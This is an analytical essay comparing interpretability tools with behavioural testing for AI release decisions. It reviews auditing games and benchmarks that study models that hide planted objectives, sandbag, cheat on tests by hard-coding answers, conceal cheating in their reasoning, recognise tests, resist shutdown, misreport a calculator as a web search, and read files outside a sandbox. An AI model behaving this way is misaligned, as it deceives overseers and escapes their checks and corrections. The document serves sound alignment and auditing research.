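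The same arithmetic applies when researchers judge new tools. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability compete with black-box methods that don't have its overhead. The work that survives is then the work that beats those methods, which may not be the work that gives the most understanding. The Google DeepMind team does allow tasks that test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal. But the critics have a point about audits, because a tool that does worse than behavioural tests overall may still be worth using if it catches models those tests miss. Researchers should measure that as well as which method scores higher.

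### A portfolio without a pass mark

Someone who wants a firm condition could accept all of this and still object that a portfolio lets a developer release a model whatever the evidence shows. If a model does well in behavioural tests but sets off a deception probe, the developer can correctly point out that probes sometimes react to the wrong thing. If the results were reversed, it could point out, also correctly, that the tests were unrealistic. Because every method has known flaws, a developer in a hurry will always have a respectable reason to ignore whichever one produced the bad result.

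The arithmetic assumes that the developer acts on every flag. If the inspection's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the inspection catches 16 of the 20 bad models that the tests miss. If the developer explains away half of those findings and releases the models, the number of bad models released rises from 4 to 12.

Nanda's arguments are mainly about what the tools can do, but they suggest a rule for releasing models. He doubts that a clean inspection means much, yet he thinks interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned. Under a rule based on these views, a clean inspection would never be enough to justify a release, but a serious finding would stop one until somebody had explained it. Such a rule would be firm without requiring anyone to prove that a model has no dangerous goals.

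Requiring a fixed score on a single tool would also tempt developers to train models to reach it, which might only teach the models to evade the tool. Nanda points out that OpenAI researchers saw this happen with written reasoning. Some models cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, and their reasoning showed it. After training that penalised such reasoning, the models still cheated a good deal, but their reasoning no longer showed it.

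The rule would still need a standard for what counts as an explanation, or a developer could accept the first harmless one. The shutdown case suggests a reasonable standard. Nanda had worried that Gemini's behaviour might be real misalignment, while his manager thought it was nothing interesting. The team tested the harmless explanation by changing the instructions. If the model had kept resisting shutdown, that would have counted against the explanation. A release rule could require a similar experiment for every serious finding, and require the developer to say beforehand which result would count against release.

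## The case for judging models by their behaviour

Google DeepMind's team explained the shutdown case by changing Gemini's instructions and watching what it did. A developer could base its whole release decision on such evidence and leave the study of internals to researchers. A model helps or harms people through what it does, so behavioural tests measure what matters. An internal reading is useful for a release decision only if it predicts behaviour, and researchers have to check that prediction against behaviour anyway.

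### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through specific neurons and the connections between them.

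Proponents of judging models by their behaviour argue that a large model is a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts influence each other through weak connections. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it may be unable to say why, because many small influences added up. A model's decision may have just as many causes.

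An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. A summary might capture the main patterns, but it would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

They also point to the field's past failures. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so the maps can't have shown much of what the model had learned. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a model called Chinchilla, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In May 2025, before Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet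 4.5, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

Their argument is strongest against trying to explain a whole model, which the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since dropped as their main aim. An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model recognises a particular test. That question may have a short answer however large the model is, just as a chemist can tell from a few samples whether a city's water is safe to drink without studying the rest of the city.

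Ayonrinde and Jaburi also reject the premise, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They want explanations to be falsifiable, so that researchers could settle the disagreement case by case by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts what a model does on new inputs.

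Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying internals from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty and then strengthening or weakening them. Contrastive vectors and steering are tools of this kind. The essay does not conclude that developers should ignore internals, so anyone using it to argue for release decisions based only on behaviour must add that even these simpler readings are too unreliable, or too hard to interpret, to affect the decision.

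### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

Medicine offers a precedent for using something without fully knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand its mechanism. The US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a new drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but does not require the maker to explain the mechanism. Many drugs with a convincing mechanism have failed in trials, which is a good reason to trust trial results over explanations of how a drug should work.

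Much of this carries over to AI. A drug company tests a drug on people like those who will take it, compares it with an existing treatment, chooses the measures of success in advance and keeps watching for side effects after approval. A developer can likewise test a model on realistic requests, compare it with the previous model, choose the measures in advance and monitor it after release. The developer also has an advantage, because recruiting another 10,000 patients can take years, while running another 10,000 test conversations mostly takes computing power.

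Outsiders can also repeat many behavioural tests without special access. Anthropic tested 14 models, including some from its competitors, through interfaces that any paying customer can use.

### Inside an automated behavioural audit

Anthropic ran those tests with Petri, an open-source auditing tool it released in October 2025. It uses one model to question the model being tested and another to judge the results.

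A researcher first writes a seed, a short description of a situation to try. One experiment tested whether a model working inside a company would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. The auditor, a second model, turns the seed into a full scenario. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, creates tools and makes up what they return. In this experiment, the target gets a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and comes across evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. The auditor responds to the target's actions and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for qualities such as deception and flattery, and the researchers read the most worrying ones.

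By changing one detail at a time, the researchers found that models were more likely to report wrongdoing when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models even tried to report a company for dumping clean water in the ocean. The researchers learned which details influenced the decision to report without examining the models' activations, and for many release decisions a developer may need no further explanation.

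Anthropic's own audits have grown. In September 2026, the company ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios to audit Claude Mythos 5.1. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios in April. Some of the newer sessions gave the model real tools on an isolated computer, and some continued real work sessions in which a model had acted recklessly.

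The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen qualities, whether or not the scenario has much to do with them, so the average scores are hard to use as a pass mark. Suppose that 21 of 2,100 scenarios tempt a model to commit fraud, and that it scores 10 out of 10 for fraud in all of them and 0 everywhere else. Its average fraud score is 0.1, which looks excellent. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

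More computing power allows more sessions, but people still write most of the scenarios. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own tests, caught Claude Fable 5.1 using a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a developer relying only on its own audit would have missed it.

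### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get more varied scenarios from its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the developer takes recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Other models grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use, and after release the developer can check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations.

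Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and where the two methods could be compared, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

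Their largest error for that model was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have relied on the forecast, released the model and exceeded the limit. Replaying would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, so the method can discover a problem even when it badly misjudges the rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

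Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI instead had a model simulate the tools' results. When this model had the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Without these materials, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

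Replaying more conversations reveals rarer failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in a million replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |

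OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A developer with more computing power could measure rarer failures, but the table's figures hold only if the graders notice every failure and old conversations contain the situations that cause it. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, users may not have asked for it yet, in which case replaying more of their old requests won't test it.

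### A trial that the subject can recognise

One weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a drug cannot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations and 2% of the tests it fails to recognise, but never in the 80% of tests it does recognise. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.4%, a fifth of the true one. Using more computing power to run a million tests instead of a thousand will make them more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 2%.

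Tests could also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing than some other Claude models to take dangerous actions once it was convinced it was in a simulation. Such a model would still be dangerous if it ever mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Patients' and doctors' expectations can affect the results of a medical trial, so researchers often hide who is getting the real drug. Replaying real conversations similarly makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model suspects a test about as often in a replay as in real use, its suspicions should change its behaviour about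 equally in both and leave the forecast roughly right.

Researchers can also make tests more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and used a classifier to reject implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being in a test, but most of the models tested misbehaved about as often as before. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how often an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often models cheated on tasks.

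If recognition had been preventing much misbehaviour, these changes should have revealed some of it. For example, if a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, its overall rate of misbehaviour will rise from 6% to 8% when the share of tests it recognises falls from 40% to 20%. But the Petri researchers relied on awareness that models expressed, and they do not know how much their changes reduced unexpressed awareness. The more realistic scenarios also made some opportunities to misbehave easier to overlook, which could have hidden an increase in misbehaviour. And Claude Sonnet 4.5 did misbehave more when researchers weakened its representation of being in a test.

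How much this weakens the comparison with a drug trial therefore depends on the system. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tells Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, that an AI audit studies a system "without direct access to the internals of that system". Metaxa works on the social effects of systems such as content filters, which cannot notice an audit, so the comparison holds up well for them. It also holds up for a language model that behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but a developer has to find out whether its model does. If the model recognises tests without saying so, the most direct check so far is to steer its activations. A developer who wants to rely on behaviour may therefore first need to look inside the model to show that doing so is reasonable.

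Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never thinks about being in a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping the prompts and detailed scenarios in most of its alignment tests separate from those it uses in training, but a model could still learn what such tests have in common.

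The developers of these methods do not recommend relying on them alone. OpenAI describes replaying as a complement to adversarial testing and to targeted work on rare risks. Its graders also need readable reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, because a misleading answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

Regulators can also approve drugs without understanding how they work partly because they can correct their mistakes. A rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time, and a regulator can withdraw the drug once enough reports come in. A developer can withdraw a model too, which is probably good enough for problems like flattery or calculator hacking. But if a model escaped its developer's control, the developer might be unable to withdraw it, even the first time this happened.

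## Does access to internals find what behavioural tests miss?

Behavioural tests can miss flaws, but this justifies inspecting a model's internals only if inspection would find those flaws. Since March 2025, researchers have tested whether it does by planting flaws in models and comparing investigators who could read the internals with those who could not. Access to internals helped in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally made results worse. Good black-box tools often did better than white-box ones.

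### The hidden-objective game

The first large auditing game, which Anthropic described in March 2025, used the model that adds chocolate to recipes. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, it was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed errors of reward models, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this had to work out what was wrong with the model.

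Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and could search its training data, while the fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers. The data might have been enough without the weights, because it included an invented study that described the flaw in plain English. Anyone who searched the data for "reward model" could find the answer without examining the model's activations.

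Later work suggests that much of the SAEs' success came from the data they were trained on. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent played the same game and won 42% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. They suspect that the SAE worked as a complicated way of searching the data for incriminating passages. Such a search is still useful to a developer, but it doesn't help if the harmful data is extremely rare, or if no particular data caused the flaw.

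Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained only on general text. Anthropic reports that when agents could not search the training data, those with the NLA found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for what the model's odd habits had in common.

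This is probably the clearest case of a white-box tool finding something that conversation with the model did not reveal. A success rate of 12% is low, but auditors can run an agent many times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 72%, compared with at most 26% for agents without an NLA. Someone would still have to identify the correct report among about nine wrong ones.

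The set-up also favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. This is fair, since a developer would also build an NLA from its own model. The second advantage, the choice of layer, is a bigger worry because an auditor of a new model would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors, and NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause.

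Searching the training data worked even better when agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, usually found it almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the flaw to come from the later stages and spent most of their time there.

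An open version of the model gives a little more support to SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same flaw in a Llama model. Two black-box tricks that made the original model mention reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new one. An ordinary SAE, not trained on the invented documents, had a feature that was active when the model exploited several different errors, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The same feature also responded to chemistry, so an auditor might not have learned much from its label. Nobody played the game with this model, so the researchers do not know whether the feature would have helped a team win.

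### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model with one flaw reveals little about how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare tools on many models. They trained four models for each of its 14 behaviours, two on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one model learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, and the other also received penalties for confessing.

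An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write the model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With no extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box. One had the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. Another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%). In each case, a second AI model wrote varied prompts and collected the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

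The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the model had been trained:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Penalties | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
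| Conversations | Penalties | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Someone who tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that white-box tools help. The success of the black-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. Text continuation found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, presumably because those models tended to produce similar documents. On the models in the last row, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

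Results for individual behaviours were also mixed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

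Two features of AuditBench's design limit what it can show about release decisions. First, every model had a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model, and the agent had ten guesses, at least nine of which could be wrong. Second, the agent received the extra tools separately, but a developer needs to know whether an SAE would find behaviours that the best black-box tools miss. Testing that would require giving some agents both kinds of tool.

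### Why useful evidence went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, sometimes because the agent hardly used it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

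Other tools gave the agent too much to follow up. Steering a model towards honesty made it falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone. Petri, the automated behavioural audit, caused a similar problem even though it is a black-box tool. Agents that could read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and they missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed.

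Even relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating.

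Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. AuditBench may therefore underestimate how much white-box tools could help a good investigator. But a stronger agent would also write better prompts, so the black-box results might improve too.

### Could the auditor have just asked?

Many such comparisons have a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If the right prompts would reveal a behaviour, a white-box tool may get credit for finding it only because the comparison group asked poor questions. With the model that was sceptical of regulation, for example, the SAE looks valuable compared with an agent that found the behaviour once in 16 runs, but not compared with one that used better prompts and found it 15 times.

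Pando, their set of 720 small models with hidden yes-or-no rules, controls for this by keeping the questions the same and varying how the models explain their answers. Each rule uses one to four of the ten fields in an input. A third of the models learned to give accurate explanations, a third learned to give false ones, and a third had no training in explaining their answers. An AI agent saw ten inputs with a model's answers, usually with one extra source of information, and predicted the model's answers to 90 more inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

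| Extra information | Model trained to give no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

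Asking a model for its reasons was the best method when it gave the real ones. When the reasons were missing or false, the two gradient methods did best, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. An auditor would most want the gradient methods in this second case, because the model's account of itself can't be trusted.

Relevance patching helped more when the agent had fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, agents using it scored about 10 points higher than agents with no tool, both for models that gave false reasons and for models that gave none. Relevance patching was also better at identifying which fields mattered than at finding the exact rule. For models that gave no reasons, it raised the agent's combined score for naming relevant fields and leaving out irrelevant ones from 61.6 to 78.4. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model behaves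 differently when logging is off may not need the exact rule.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's reading gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the ten answers, the stated reasons and the new input. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives about 0.69 nats. A reading that gives 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

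The proof starts from the best possible guess, which is the more likely answer. If the chance of "yes" is p, this guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. A reading that changes the chance from p to q can raise the probability of guessing correctly by at most |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of this size requires at least 2(q − p)² nats of information. Rearranging this and averaging over all possible readings gives the limit.

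Suppose the odds are even, and a reading moves the chance of "yes" to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The reading gives 0.0201 nats, which limits the gain in accuracy to 10.03 points, so the auditor gets almost all of the possible gain. Now suppose the chance of "yes" starts at 80% and moves to 70% or 90%. This reading gives more information, 0.032 nats, and the limit is 12.7 points. But the auditor guesses "yes" in both cases, so the reading changes no decisions and accuracy stays at 80%.

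If a model's stated reasons already reveal its whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. This limit applies to an ideal auditor, who would never do worse with more information. The agents in AuditBench did worse with some tools, so the practical value of a reading also depends on who uses it.

Pando's models have only 2 billion weights, their rules are tidy, and the agent could not choose its own questions. A real audit would be harder in most of these respects. Zhong and colleagues checked whether they had used the tools badly by having another AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best version beat relevance patching by 1 or 2 points, and the search found no new source of useful information.

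### Telling flawed models from sound ones

In the games described so far, there was always a flaw for investigators to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without one. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them harmless quirks to confuse the auditors.

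In the first phase, the auditing team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model sound.

Transcripts and prompts misled the auditors because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model and the harmless oddities looked suspicious. Deception probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also reacted to oddities such as double negatives, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust the results. The most effective method was training a model on one correct answer to the test, which restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than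 for proving it. The games involved only one auditing team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Deliberate concealment was a large part of the difficulty. Anthropic's auditors had more success with models that did not try to hide what they were doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models.

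### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried three white-box tools on behaviour that had arisen by itself. They built an automated system that ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, looked for unexpected answers, and then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers.

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(10, 2). The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 answers, which suggests that the original names had misled it.

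The researchers turned these experiments into a test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma or a smaller Qwen model.

A weak investigator is a less plausible explanation for this result than for AuditBench's. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, again without any gain.

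The tools' readings usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's explanations explicitly stated what caused the change in only 0.6% of cases. Planted flaws are easier to spot because they tend to appear in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation. An auditor who sees "reward model bias" in the activations for an omelette recipe has an obvious lead, but learns nothing new from seeing "max" and "min" in the activations for code that contains those words.

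How much this matters for safety audits depends on what the auditors want to know. Anyone who can edit the prompt can find this kind of cause without reading activations, and auditors mostly want white-box tools for things they cannot check by editing the prompt, such as whether a model silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues think that failing on questions with known answers is a bad sign for questions without them. That seems right for questions about what caused a behaviour, but is less clear for silent recognition of a test, because a thought about being tested could stand out in the activations much as a planted flaw does.

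The experiment also left out the gradient methods that had done best in Pando. The researchers ruled out steering and activation patching because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. The three tools they chose all describe activations, whereas a gradient estimates what would happen if an input changed, which is much closer to what the agent had to predict.

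Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs help auditors think of explanations. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the answers in Russian and the tool that returned 492. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the tool that returned 492, both models named the right cause first every time.

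This weakens the claim that an auditor would not have thought of these explanations without an NLA. But somebody had already noticed and described the behaviour, and an NLA might still help an auditor search thousands of transcripts for behaviour worth investigating. When the behaviour is already known, choosing between several plausible causes may be the harder task, and the three tools made no difference there.

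### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Most successes of white-box tools involve planted flaws, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that planting a flaw often makes it easier to read. They studied 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated pieces of web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

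Although the web text was unrelated to the training, the activation differences for the baking model translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about cake-baking methods. An AI agent with this kind of information scored more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general subject of its training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

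The likely reason is that the training examples all had something in common, so the model learned to lean towards their subject all the time. Adding unrelated text to the training mostly removed the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. A commercial model trains on a huge variety of material, so a flaw it picks up may leave no such trace.

AuditBench's results fit this explanation. Its models that learned the planted behaviour from conversations were also trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations, and white-box tools were almost no help in auditing them. The tools helped only with models that learned the behaviour from documents, and every document described it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

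But careless training can also make a flaw harder to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in a small model, using up to seven training methods for each, and found that a quirk's readability depended strongly on the method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 19 of these models and compared two that showed the baking quirk equally often, about 71% of the time. The logit lens showed words related to the quirk more often in the model that still chatted normally than in the one that had begun to repeat itself. Across all 19, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

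Wang and colleagues found similar damage in Pando. They took 80 of its models that had not been trained to give reasons and measured how natural their written reasoning was on ordinary maths problems. The models scored 46.7% as high as the original model, and one model shown as an example gave no reason when asked to explain an answer. They then retrained all 80 to follow the same rules with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. This repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because of how the models were trained. The correlation doesn't prove this, because retraining changed many things about the models at once.

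Catch rates from auditing games could therefore overstate or understate how often auditors would catch natural flaws, and the error may differ between tools. Concealment adds further uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to sandbag directly, without having to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditors' methods.

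Wang and colleagues propose a simple way to make planted flaws more realistic. After training a model organism, they mix its weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the full flaw and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. A researcher can look for a value in between at which the flaw is still reliable and the model otherwise behaves normally. Wang and colleagues used this method to build models with flaws that a medical system could plausibly learn from its data, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Again, an AI auditor's success at finding these biases varied with how well the models had kept their general abilities and natural behaviour.

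## How much is lost when internals are made readable?

A white-box tool can miss a flaw because its output leaves out the evidence. A list of active features or a few paragraphs of English cannot capture everything in an activation. Shorter descriptions are easier to read but tend to have lower fidelity, meaning they match the model's computation less closely.

A summary of an activation may omit content, a replacement model may do a different computation from the original, and a label may misdescribe a correctly identified feature. A tool can avoid one of these errors and still make the others.

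### Small concepts and rare ones

Researchers usually use the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to report how much a summary keeps. Suppose a model's activations have 100 units of variance, and a dangerous concept, such as an intention to deceive, accounts for 1 of them. A summary with an FVE of 0.75 keeps 75 units and loses 25. The lost units may include all of the dangerous concept or none of it, and the FVE is the same either way.

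If a concept carries a share p of the variance, the FVE guarantees only this much:

share of the concept kept ≥ 1 − (1 − FVE) / p

With p = 0.01 and an FVE of 0.75, the right-hand side is −24, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee begins only above an FVE of 0.99, and at 0.995 it covers half the concept. Current tools are well short of 0.99. NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports 0.7 to 0.8 on two small models.

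This is the worst case, and a real summary may do much better. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variance on average might account for 20% at the moment the model deceives someone, which is when an auditor most needs to see it.

Training does little to make a tool keep rare concepts, however. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variation on that token. Leaving it out lowers the FVE by 0.1/10,000, so 0.75 becomes 0.74999. Learning a concept that accounts for the same share of variation but appears on every tenth token improves the training score 1,000 times as much. An SAE with a limited number of features will therefore tend to use them for common concepts, even when the rare ones are dangerous.

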